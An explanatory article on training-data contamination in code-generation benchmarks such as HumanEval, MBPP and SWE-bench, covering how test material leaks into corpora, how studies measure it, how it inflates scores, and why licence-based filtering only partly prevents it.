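# Training-data leakage in evaluating language models on code, and licence filtering as a way to avoid it

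## What is training-data leakage, and what has a software licence to do with it?

Training-data leakage, or contamination, occurs when a language model's training data contains material that evaluators use to test the model. Tests of programming ability are especially vulnerable because developers train models on public code and evaluators draw many test problems from the same code. If the training data included the answer to a problem, the model may pass by recalling it, and its score is then weak evidence of how it would do on a problem whose answer was not in the data.

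One remedy relies on software licences, the terms on which programmers let others reuse their code. Many training collections include only code under permissive licences, which allow nearly any reuse on light conditions. Some evaluators therefore build tests from code under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes derived software to share it under the same terms. Those collections are supposed to exclude copyleft code, so a model trained on them should not have seen the test code.

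### How a code model learns and how evaluators test it

A corpus is the collection of text and code that developers train a model on. During training, the model receives a stretch of the corpus and assigns probabilities to what comes next, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the true continuation more likely. This process is repeated a very large number of times. It teaches the model general regularities, such as how programmers write a loop in Python, but it can also enable the model to reproduce particular files.

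Much public code is stored on GitHub, a website where programmers keep repositories, each holding a project's files and their change history. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe the training data for Codex, an early OpenAI code model. In May 2020 they collected 179 GB of Python files from 54 million public repositories, then cut this to 159 GB by removing files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits. They list no filter for licences.

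Evaluators compare models using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In the older coding benchmarks, each task is to write one short function. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with Codex, has 164 such tasks. The model receives the function's name, its inputs and a short description. The function `incr_list`, for example, should return a list with every element increased by 1, and its description includes the example that [1, 2, 3] should give [2, 3, 4]. The model writes the body, and a program runs it against unit tests, which call the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers.

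A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so Chen and colleagues score it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes every test. They draw n = 200 attempts per task, count the number c that pass, and average this quantity over all tasks:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the 200 all fail. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the share of attempts that pass. Codex scored 28.8% with one attempt per task and 70.2% with 100.

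*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced a similar benchmark, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP). Crowdworkers wrote its 974 tasks, each with a problem statement of about a sentence, a reference solution and three tests. One task asks for a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse, such as 73, which is 2 × 37 − 1. The prompt includes the problem statement and the three tests.

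Both teams considered leakage. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to problems from many sources, including more than ten repositories of solutions to problems on the contest site Codeforces. They conceded that a problem written by hand may not be new. The crowdworkers who wrote MBPP could consult the internet, and Austin and colleagues compared the reference solutions with their own training data and found little overlap.

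Repository repair, the task in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), is a larger job. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The model receives the issue text, which averages 195 words, and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. It must produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The reference solution, or gold patch, is the human-written patch that resolved the issue. It edits 33 lines on average, and a model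 can pass with a quite different patch.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software developers had checked by hand. It illustrates the grading with a bug in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that calling the function `kernS` on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" crashed. A fail-to-pass test, which fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed, checks that the call returns the right expression. Pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the fix, check that a patch has not broken anything else. A model's patch must pass both sets of tests, which the model is not shown.

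The answer is public even when the tests are hidden, because the gold patch is the change that the maintainers merged before the benchmark existed. Any copy of the repository made after the merge includes the repaired file. A model's training cutoff is the date after which no material entered its training data. If that date falls after the merge, the training data may include the answer. OpenAI warned in the same 2024 announcement that models trained on broad internet data were likely to be contaminated on these tasks.

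### Why a leaked answer makes a score ambiguous

Leakage is a property of the training corpus, while memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce specific training material. A model may have trained on a file and still be unable to reproduce it. Generalisation is success on tasks that the model could not have solved by recalling training material, and it is usually what people want a coding score to measure.

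Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and the solutions to four of them were in a model's training data. The model passes those four and three of the other six, for a score of seven. One of the leaked tasks asks for a function that converts Roman numerals to ordinary numbers. The function passes its unit tests whether the model worked out the conversion or reproduced a file. Had nothing leaked, the model might have passed as few as three tasks or as many as seven, assuming that seeing an answer beforehand never hurts. Suppose a second model, with no leaked answers, passes five. The first model has the higher published score, but it might have scored lower than the second without the leak. An evaluator who does not know which tasks leaked cannot set them aside and compare the models on the rest.

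Leakage has affected real benchmarks. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), researchers had one model question three others about each SWE-bench Verified task, over up to 15 turns, to see what they could recall. Every model they tested reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identifier. The researchers compare leakage to giving students the questions and answers before an exam, because even students who have not memorised the answers will do better for having seen them. A model may therefore have gained from seeing a patch even if it cannot recite it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

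An evaluator who has a copy of the training corpus can search it for the test material and remove any overlap, which researchers call decontamination. Evaluators of commercial models often have no copy. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) reports that the evaluators could not prevent leakage into their test set from Codex's training data because they did not know what that data was. Evaluators without access to a corpus can still use licences to reason about what it contains.

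### The licence families

Copyright covers code from the moment someone writes it. A licence is the owner's permission for others to use the code on stated conditions. The table groups licences by the families in Blue Oak Council's *The Blue Oak Guide to Copyleft*, with a last row for code that has no licence.

| Family | Examples | What someone who reuses the code must do |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, BSD, Apache 2.0 | Keep the copyright and licence notices; the new software may be closed |
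| Weak copyleft | MPL 2.0, LGPL | On giving copies to others, share the source of the licensed code and of any changes to it |
| Strong copyleft | GPL | On giving copies to others, share the source of the whole larger program built with the code |
| Network copyleft | AGPL | Share as under strong copyleft, and also when others use the program over a network |
| No licence | – | Get the owner's permission, or rely on an exception in copyright law |

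Permissive licences set very few conditions. The *MIT License*, as listed in SPDX's public catalogue of licences, lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the software, provided that copies keep the copyright and permission notice.

Copyleft licences differ mainly in how far the duty to share reaches. Mozilla's *MPL 2.0 FAQ* gives a rough scale, in which the duty covers individual files under the MPL, a library under the LGPL, and all software based on the code under the GPL. A company that builds a GPL component into its product and sells copies must therefore offer its customers the source of the whole product. If the component is under the MPL, the company must offer only the source of the MPL files, including its changes to them.

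Most of these duties begin when someone distributes the software. Mozilla states that a company may use and modify MPL code internally without any obligations. The GPL likewise doesn't require a company to share its source when it runs the software on its own servers, because customers use the program without receiving a copy. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007) covers this case by requiring an operator who modifies the program to offer the modified source to everyone who uses it over the network.

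Code with no licence is the most restricted of all, although people often assume it is free to use. GitHub's *Licensing a repository* explains that the owner keeps all rights and nobody else may reproduce, distribute or build on the work. GitHub's terms of service let other users view a public repository and fork it (make their own copy on the site), but *No License* points out that this does not give them the right to use, modify or share the code for any purpose.

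None of these terms mentions training a model, and the AGPL dates from 2007. Courts would have to decide whether a trained model, or the code it writes, counts as a work based on its training code, so developers who exclude copyleft code are avoiding a legal risk. *The Heap* (Katzy, Popescu et al., 2025) describes such code as unattractive for training because it might oblige the model's users to publish all of their own code. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) refers to legal barriers to putting it in commercial corpora. Developers don't always exclude the code with the most restrictive terms. According to *The Heap*, many large corpora include unlicensed code along with permissively licensed code, though the owner of unlicensed code has granted fewer rights than the owner of GPL code.

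### The argument for licence filtering

Two different rules are called licence filtering. A training-side licence filter admits code to a corpus only if its licence is on an approved list, as in The Stack, a public corpus of permissively licensed code. A test-side licence filter takes test code only from projects whose licence should have kept them out of training corpora, so it depends on training-side filtering. Katzy and colleagues used a test-side filter to build The Heap, a collection of copyleft files for evaluation, and Deng and colleagues used one to build the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench.

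1. The models under test were trained on corpora that exclude copyleft code.
2. The test code is copyleft.
3. Licence labels are correct, and every copy of the code carries them.
4. So the test code was not in the training data.
5. So the score measures generalisation.

Evaluators control whether premise 2 holds, since they choose the test code. The argument can fail at premise 1, premise 3, or the step from 4 to 5.

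Premise 1 is about what developers did, often in private, so filtering the test code by licence cannot make it true. If a developer trained on all public code, choosing public test code by its licence does not prevent leakage.

Premise 3 depends on how licences are recorded. A training-side filter uses licence labels, which usually describe whole repositories. GitHub assigns a label by comparing the repository's licence file with a short list of known licences, and warns that this method makes mistakes. If someone copies a GPL file into a project with an MIT licence file, the copy passes the filter as MIT code. One such copy puts the test code in the corpus, even if the filter correctly rejected the original.

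The step from 4 to 5 can fail even when the test files were absent. A permissively licensed project may solve the same problem in nearly the same way, and text about a project circulates separately from its code. OpenAI describes a task from Django, a web framework, whose tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue text does not explicitly specify. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled from the release notes that Django had introduced the parameter around version 4.1. Django is not a copyleft project, but release notes for a copyleft one could reach a corpus in the same way, and a filter that checks the licences of code files would not catch them. Problems unrelated to leakage also distort scores. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, and some of those have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass.

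## How does test material get into a code corpus, and how much is there?

*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) traces contamination to three sources. Test material can enter the training data directly, usually because developers download it from the web along with other code. It can also enter through synthetic data, if the model that wrote the data worked from benchmark tasks. The third source is developers choosing between versions of a model by their benchmark scores. This can inflate the chosen version's score, but it isn't leakage in the strict sense because it puts no test material in the corpus.

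### Benchmark files, merged fixes and copies

Evaluators often publish benchmarks on GitHub so that others can run them, and people then copy the files into their own projects. Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for the text of every HumanEval prompt. Each prompt appeared at least 43 times, with a median of 99, and many of the hits were exact duplicates. A developer who removed OpenAI's HumanEval repository from a crawl of GitHub could still have dozens of copies of every task.

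In repository repair, the merged fix can leak even if nobody copies the benchmark, because corpus builders usually download the newest version of a project. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) checked six bug-fixing benchmarks against The Stack v2, a larger successor to The Stack with a cutoff of September 2023. The corpus contained all 12 source repositories of SWE-bench Verified and 78.9% of its gold patches. It also contained 62.4% to 78.0% of the patches in each of the other five benchmarks.

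A fix can also be much older than the benchmark that uses it. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) tested CodeGen-multi, a model whose training data ended in 2022, on repaired files from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. These files were more predictable to the model than new code from 2024, as measured by the probability it gave to each file's true text. SWE-bench appeared in 2023, but some of its fixes date from 2017, so the model could have trained on them before they became tasks.

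More recent models can recall some of these fixes. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had human experts split each SWE-bench Verified issue into small pieces and reveal them to a model over several rounds, from broad to specific. The prompt included the task's identifier and part of the issue, but none of the project's files. After each round, the experts looked for correct details that the prompt had not supplied. For every model, they found such details in more than 65% of tasks, and in more than 18% the model recalled parts of the patch or the tests. The 65% figure includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which it might do from knowledge of the project without having seen the fix. The 18% figure is stronger evidence that the answers were in the training data. OpenAI's 2026 audit found similar recall. According to *SWE Atlas*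 (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Anthropic screens SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorisation and leaves the flagged ones out of its headline scores.

Code also spreads through forks and vendoring, where a programmer copies another project's files into a repository. For *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) downloaded repositories containing 51.76 billion files, of which only 5.28 billion were distinct. An old copy can preserve an answer that the main project has since rewritten. Wu and colleagues found that for 3.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, The Stack v2 contained the patch but the project's latest version before the cutoff did not. The figure was 10% to 12% for three Java benchmarks, and they attribute it to outdated forks and clones.

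Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, traced leaked tasks to particular repositories in the training data of StarCoder, an open code model. One repository was a user's copy of QuixBugs, a benchmark of 40 short programs with one-line bugs, and it included the fixes. Eight of the 20 repositories with the most leaked material had LeetCode in their names. LeetCode is a website of practice problems, and its users often post their solutions on GitHub. A benchmark that borrows problems from such a site therefore already has public answers when it is released.

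Test answers also appear in prose. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups among the ways test material reaches training data. Release notes like Django's can also reveal a detail that a hidden test requires. Zhou and colleagues attribute the overlap they found for SWE-bench to GitHub issues in the training data, but they searched only source files, so their count can't show how much came from issue threads. A search for matching code misses explanations in English, and most measurements of overlap leave these out.

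Evaluators can leak a benchmark by running it. If they test a commercial model over the internet, their prompts reach the company that runs the model, which may later train on a sample of its customers' requests. Matton and colleagues looked for signs of this by giving a commercial system incomplete HumanEval prompts. One prompt asked for a function, `order_by_points`, that sorts a list of integers in ascending order, and stopped at the word "according". The model added that the function should sort by the sum of the digits and break ties by position in the original list, as the full prompt specifies. The task was very probably in the model's training data, but it could have come from one of the many copies on GitHub.

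### Synthetic data

Developers of coding models rely heavily on synthetic data. Matton and colleagues describe a typical pipeline in which developers collect prompts for coding tasks, have an existing model write solutions and unit tests, and keep the solutions that pass the tests. If some of the prompts come from a benchmark, the new dataset contains tasks from that benchmark in altered form, with answers.

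To look for this, the researchers turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared HumanEval and MBPP with two popular synthetic datasets. Most HumanEval prompts had a close neighbour in evol-instruct, a set of about 110,000 prompts, and some of the neighbours are plainly copies. For example, the HumanEval task `x_or_y` is to write a function that returns x if n is prime and y otherwise. Its examples are (7, 34, 12), which should give 34, and (15, 8, 5), which should give 5. A prompt in evol-instruct sets the same task in C++, in more laboured wording but with the same function name and numbers.

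Other matches are weaker evidence of copying. MBPP and evol-instruct both have a task on the perimeter of a square, but two people could easily think of that independently. Matton and colleagues point out that there are only so many short, self-contained problems, and that a large synthetic dataset may cover most of them without any copying.

They also added evol-instruct to the training data of one of Cohere's Command R models. Its score rose by 9% on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP, but did not change on Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP), a set of 161 new problems that they had commissioned from experienced programmers. The new problems are harder, which may account for some of the difference. But the model solved only about a third of them, so a general improvement in coding could still have raised its score.

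Di, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *TRACER*, compared three coding benchmarks with three datasets used to train models further after their main training. They used embeddings to select pairs of similar-looking tasks, then labelled a sample of 540 by hand. In 29 pairs, both tasks required the same function, and in 108, one task was a minor variant of the other. Because they sampled only similar-looking pairs, these counts show that such overlap exists but not how common it is.

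### Choosing a model by its score

A developer usually has several versions of a model to choose from, such as copies saved at different points in training. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 50% chance of passing any HumanEval task. Their scores will differ by luck, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 164) ≈ 0.039

or 3.9 percentage points. If their results are independent, the best of the ten will score about 56% on average, six points more than it deserves, although none of them has seen a test task. In practice, versions of one model tend to pass the same tasks, so the gain would be smaller.

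Matton and colleagues compare this practice to p-hacking, in which a researcher runs many analyses and reports the one that gives the desired result. Their evidence is that models rank differently on different tests. Of 28 models, Mistral Large ranked first on HumanEval and fifth on LBPP, Claude 3 Haiku fell from eighth to fourteenth, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first. Leaked tasks or ordinary differences in what models are good at could also produce this pattern, so it is weak evidence about how developers choose. Every model scored lower on LBPP than on HumanEval, but the programmers who wrote LBPP were told to find problems that a strong model could not solve.

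### What the early searches found

Between 2022 and 2025, several groups searched open corpora for test material. Their figures vary widely, mainly because they looked for different things.

Kocetkov and colleagues searched the Python files they had collected for the exact text of HumanEval and MBPP prompts only after training several models on the files and discovering that some of the training sets were contaminated. In the set that included code under all licences, 338 files contained a HumanEval prompt and one contained an MBPP prompt. In the set restricted to permissive licences, the numbers were 336 and zero. Removing near duplicates, which are files very similar to another file in the set, still left 291 and 292 files with HumanEval prompts in the two sets. These are counts of files, so they don't show how many of the 164 HumanEval tasks leaked, and an exact search misses reworded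 prompts.

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched for solutions instead. They used Python files from The Stack and the GitHub portion of The Pile, an older open corpus of text and code. For each task they took the benchmark's reference solution and moved a window of the same length through every file, one character at a time. They scored each stretch of code by how few single-character edits would turn it into the solution, with 100 for identical text. They then rescored the 500 best matches with Dolos, a plagiarism detector that compares the structure of programs and ignores the names of variables. The final score was the higher of the two:

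S(p, p\*) = max(S_surface(p, p\*), S_semantic(p, p\*))

Here p is the code from the corpus and p\* is the reference solution. Each measure catches copies that the other misses. One program in The Stack had the same structure as an MBPP solution but used different names, and it scored 79 on text and 93 on structure. Another was an MBPP solution that had been commented out. It scored 91 on text but zero on structure, because Python ignores comments.

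Riddell and colleagues counted a task as seen if its best match scored 100. By this standard, models trained on The Stack had seen 18.9% of HumanEval and 20.8% of the MBPP test set, and they passed a larger share of the seen tasks than of the rest. The figures for The Pile were 12.2% for HumanEval and 3.6% for MBPP. The version of The Stack they searched had already been decontaminated by string matching, which evidently left many solutions in place.

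Some of these matches are false. One MBPP solution counts the numbers in a list that are zero or more, and it got a perfect structural score against a program that counts numbers that are zero or less. Other matches are genuine but may be unrelated to the benchmark. One MBPP solution returns N − 1, and many programmers must have written that without having heard of MBPP. Both kinds of match help explain how a fifth of MBPP's solutions could be in The Stack when Kocetkov and colleagues found none of its prompts in the permissive files. The search also missed some solutions, because it covered only one per task and most tasks have several.

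Zhou and colleagues covered far more benchmarks, 83 in all, counting variants separately. They compared every task with the Python, Java or C/C++ files in StarCoder's training data, which comes from The Stack. They broke each text into overlapping pairs of neighbouring tokens and measured similarity by the share of pairs that two texts have in common:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the two sets of pairs. A hashing technique made it unnecessary to compute this value in full for all 1.7 trillion combinations. Programmers checked the combinations flagged as above 0.7 by hand and confirmed 28% as duplicates. The average leakage rate was 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C/C++. The table gives some of the highest and lowest rates.

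| Benchmark | Task | Leaked tasks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | Repair one-line bugs | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| BigCloneBench | Recognise duplicated Java code | 508 of 912 | 55.7% |
| BugsInPy | Repair bugs in Python projects | 55 of 501 | 11.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolve GitHub issues | 53 of 500 | 10.6% |
| HumanEval | Write a short function | 3 of 164 | 1.8% |
| MBPP | Write a short function | 4 of 974 | 0.4% |
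| DS-1000 | Write data-science code | 0 of 1,000 | 0% |
| LiveCodeBench (code generation) | Solve contest problems | 0 of 511 | 0% |

The paper also gives a leakage rate of 10.8% for APPS, a large set of contest problems, but its count of 108 leaked tasks out of 10,000 comes to 1.1%. Its average of 12.5% for program repair is high almost entirely because of QuixBugs. The other eight repair benchmarks average about 1.5%.

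For HumanEval, Zhou and colleagues report a rate about a tenth of the one Riddell and colleagues found in The Stack. Much of the gap probably comes from the unit of comparison. If a 500-line file contains a complete ten-line solution, the solution accounts for only a small share of the file's token pairs, and the similarity stays far below 0.7. A sliding window finds that solution but also produces more chance matches. The rates in LessLeak-Bench are therefore closer to a minimum, because they cover tasks that make up most of a training file. A similar explanation applies to SWE-bench Verified, where Zhou and colleagues found 10.6% and Wu and colleagues found 78.9%. Wu and colleagues looked for the patch itself and searched a newer, larger corpus.

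### Models that recite whole test sets

Outsiders can't run searches like these on the unpublished corpora of most current models. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, examined the models' output instead. They tested four public base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further to follow instructions. For HumanEval, they gave each model three solved examples and one new task, and let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted a different task as leaked only if the model then wrote out that task's complete prompt and complete reference solution, neither of which was in the input. They ignored differences in capitalisation and spacing but accepted no rewording.

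The study covered 20 benchmarks, four of them on code. In the table, the first figure is the share of tasks that the model reproduced along with the reference solution, and the figure in brackets is the share for which it reproduced at least the task description.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% (22.0%) | 6.7% (18.9%) | 73.8% (78.0%) | 96.3% (98.2%) |
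| HumanEval+ | 2.4% (23.2%) | 2.4% (17.7%) | 7.9% (72.0%) | 6.1% (98.8%) |
| MBPP | 0.0% (1.4%) | 0.0% (3.8%) | 0.4% (2.8%) | 9.2% (25.4%) |
| MBPP+ | 0.3% (3.2%) | 0.0% (4.0%) | 0.3% (4.2%) | 7.4% (44.7%) |

After solving HumanEval task 66, ERNIE-5.5-Flash wrote out tasks 67 to 70 in order, including the original's misspelling of "example" as "examble". Solutions scattered across GitHub would not normally keep the benchmark's order, so the training data probably included the HumanEval file or a full copy of it. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ use the same questions as the originals but add more tests, and their reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced nearly all the HumanEval+ questions but few of its solutions, which suggests that it learned the questions from the original HumanEval.

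Qin and colleagues also recomputed the scores with every leaked task marked as a failure. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%. Its average over all 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four models. The recomputed score is a lower bound on what the model can do, because the model might have solved many of the leaked tasks without having seen them. A low leakage rate doesn't show that a model hasn't seen the tasks, since the method detects only what the model recites.

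Hidden tests can leak too. In one task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for AI agents that work through a command line, the agent must harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions give no vocal ranges, but the hidden tests check for them. When Qin and colleagues asked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges. They then had the model attempt 63 tasks normally and used an automatic judge to look for hidden requirements in its reasoning. The judge flagged nine tasks, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3. They suspect that the material entered during post-training, but their results don't establish how it got there.

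### Why a permissive-only corpus still contains tests

People who publish benchmarks generally want others to reuse them, and a permissive licence allows this. The HumanEval repository is under the MIT licence, so its files pass a permissive licence filter. Identical copies in repositories with no licence also pass, because Kocetkov and colleagues admitted a file to The Stack's permissive set if at least one repository containing it had a permissive licence. Restricting the corpus to permissive licences cut the number of Python files by 78%, from 106.9 million to 23.6 million, but removed only two of the 338 files that contained HumanEval prompts.

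Most of the 12 projects behind SWE-bench have permissive licences too. Django, scikit-learn and Astropy have BSD licences, pytest has the MIT licence and Requests has Apache 2.0. Pylint is an exception, with a GPL licence. Ramos and colleagues searched version 1.0 of The Stack, which includes only permissively licensed code, for the repositories behind five bug benchmarks. They found 83.3% of those behind SWE-bench Lite, 94.1% of those behind BugsInPy and 80.0% of those behind Defects4J, a widely used set of Java bugs. Some fixes in these repositories may be too recent to be in the corpus, but the licence filter doesn't exclude them.

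Tests built from copyleft code would not pass the filter in this way, as long as the project and its forks keep their licence files. But the filter does not apply to test prompts that a company collects from its customers, or to synthetic tasks generated by a model trained on the copyleft code, because neither comes from a repository with a licence to check.

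## How much does leakage raise a model's score?

A leaked answer raises a score only if it lets the model pass a task it would otherwise have failed, so the number of leaked tasks doesn't show how much leakage has raised the score. Researchers have estimated the effect in two ways. In observational studies, they compare an existing model's results on leaked and clean tasks. In controlled studies, they train a model on a known amount of test material and compare it with a model trained without any.

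### From leaked share to score

Let p be the share of a benchmark's tasks that leaked, l the model's success rate on those tasks, and c its success rate on the clean ones. The observed score is

pl + (1 − p)c

Suppose that 20% of a benchmark's tasks leaked into model A's training data, and that A passes 90% of the leaked tasks and 40% of the clean ones. Its overall score is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%. If the leaked tasks are as hard as the others, A would have scored 40% without the leak, so leakage added ten points. Model B, whose training data contained none of the tasks, scores 45%. The published scores therefore put A five points ahead of B, when it would have been five points behind without the leak.

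With the same leaked share, A would have scored 41% and stayed behind B if it had passed only 45% of the leaked tasks, and would have scored 52% if it had passed all of them. The inflation is p(l − c), which can't exceed p(1 − c), so a model that passes 90% of clean tasks could gain at most two percentage points from this leak.

Leakage doesn't cancel out when two models have seen the same tasks, either. Suppose B also trained on the leaked 20% of the tasks but memorised less, and passes 55% of them. Its score rises to 47%, still below A's. At the top of some leaderboards, much smaller effects could change the order. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, reports that the best SWE-bench Verified score on one leaderboard in September 2026 was 97.0% and the third best was 96.2%. The difference is four tasks out of 500.

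All of this assumes that the leaked tasks are no easier than the rest. Let c′ be the rate at which the model would have passed the leaked tasks if they had not leaked. The inflation is then p(l − c′), and the gap that an observational study measures has two parts:

l − c = (l − c′) + (c′ − c)

Only the first part comes from leakage. If A would have passed 80% of the leaked tasks anyway, it would have scored 48% without the leak, so leakage added two points instead of ten. Removing the leaked tasks would still lower the score from 50% to 40%, mostly because those tasks were easy. This is a realistic concern because short, common exercises are both easy and likely to have solutions widely available on GitHub.

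### Comparing leaked and clean tasks

Riddell and colleagues report that StarCoderBase-15.5B did much better on tasks whose solutions they had found in The Stack. It passed 71.2% of the 104 such tasks in MBPP and 33.8% of the other 396. On HumanEval, it passed 64.5% of the 31 such tasks and 22.6% of the rest. Removing these tasks lowers its score from 41.6% to 33.8% on MBPP and from 30.5% to 22.6% on HumanEval.

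To check whether the 104 MBPP tasks StarCoderBase had seen were simply easier, the study used CodeGen-NL-16B, whose training data, The Pile, has solutions to only two of them. CodeGen-NL-16B passed 11.5% of the 104 tasks and 19.6% of the whole test set, so it found the 104 harder than average. This is good evidence that StarCoderBase benefited from having seen the solutions, although two models trained on different data may not find the same tasks hard.

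The check doesn't work for HumanEval, because The Pile has solutions to 16 of the 31 tasks. Difficulty may also affect other comparisons. StarCoderBase passed 55.6% of the 18 MBPP tasks with solutions in The Pile and 41.1% of the others, although its training corpus had solutions to only two of those 18. The difference is only two or three tasks, but it suggests that models trained on The Pile would have done somewhat better on those 18 tasks than on the others even without the leak.

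Removing leaked tasks did not change the order of the three largest models in the study, but it brought their scores closer together. StarCoderBase led Pythia-12B, which was trained on The Pile, by 23.8 points on MBPP. The lead fell to 13.9 points after Riddell and colleagues removed each model's leaked tasks, meaning those with a match above 80 in its training corpus.

A model can fail a task even if it has seen a solution in training. One MBPP task asks for the sum n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) and so on. The Stack has at least ten programs similar to the reference solution, but StarCoderBase added up all the integers below n instead. Riddell and colleagues suggest that the hard part is understanding the description, and having seen the code may not help with that.

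Zhou and colleagues report a larger ratio for APPS, where StarCoder-7B's success rate was 4.9 times as high on leaked tasks as on the rest. If the two groups are equally hard, which they may well not be, leakage multiplies the overall score by 1 + 3.9p, where p is the share of tasks leaked. The increase is then about 4% or 42%, depending on which of the paper's two conflicting leakage rates for APPS is right.

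For repository repair, Wu and colleagues flagged a task if the model had apparently trained on the project and the fix was still in the code just before the training cutoff. They removed the flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench, which covers more programming languages. On tasks of medium difficulty, the success rates of the top ten submissions fell by more than 20% of their original values. Comparing tasks within a difficulty band removes some of the confounding, but tasks in a band such as "one to four hours of work" can still vary considerably in difficulty.

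The drop shrank from 40% for models from 2023 to 5% for models from 2025, which Wu and colleagues attribute to better generalisation. That is plausible, but part of the change could come from the ceiling in the formula, because a model that already passes most clean tasks has little left to gain from leaked ones.

Observational comparisons can make leakage appear to lower a model's score. *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that code models generally did better on recent code, and on code whose structure the researchers had changed, than on code from before the models' training cutoffs. Having seen a file should not make a model worse at it, so the sets of code probably also differed in a way that hid any benefit from leakage.

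### Repetitions and model size

Controlled studies avoid much of this problem because the researchers decide which tasks leak. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on web text with added questions and answers from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. These benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning, not code. The researchers divided the questions into groups with the same mix of benchmarks, left one group out of the training text, and inserted each of the others a different number of times. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly.

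| Parameters | Held back | Inserted 4 times | Inserted 12 times | Inserted 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four repetitions added 6 points for the smallest model and more than 15 for the largest. In preliminary runs, a single insertion often added only one or two points, which was within the margin of error.

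A model must remember much more to write out a solution than to answer a multiple-choice question, which only requires it to give the right option a higher probability than the others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied this with MATH, a benchmark whose test set has 5,000 competition mathematics problems. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on corpora containing from 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set, with a separate model for each number of copies.

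With up to 10 copies of the test problems in the training data, scores stayed close to those of models trained without them. At around 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised solutions without learning the mathematics. Models this small can solve almost none of these problems without having seen them, so nearly all of the contaminated models' correct answers came from recall. A stronger model would gain less from leakage because it could already solve more of the problems.

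Even one copy had a measurable effect on the models' loss, which is lower the more probable a model finds the true text. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the loss on the test set to a curve,

L(C) = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

where C is the computing power used in training and E is the loss that would remain however large C became. For clean corpora they estimated E at 3.594. Almost all the contaminated models got below that, including those that had seen a single copy. The estimate of E relies on extending the curve far beyond the models they trained. Still, the contrast with the scores is useful: a leak can change the probabilities a model assigns to test answers without letting it pass more tasks.

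### What further training does

Developers usually keep training a model on other text after it has seen the leaked material, which weakens the effect. Bordt and colleagues measure training in multiples of the Chinchilla amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. When they trained the 124-million-parameter model on twice that amount, 12 repetitions of the leaked material spread through the text added 18 points. At 15 times, they could no longer detect a gain.

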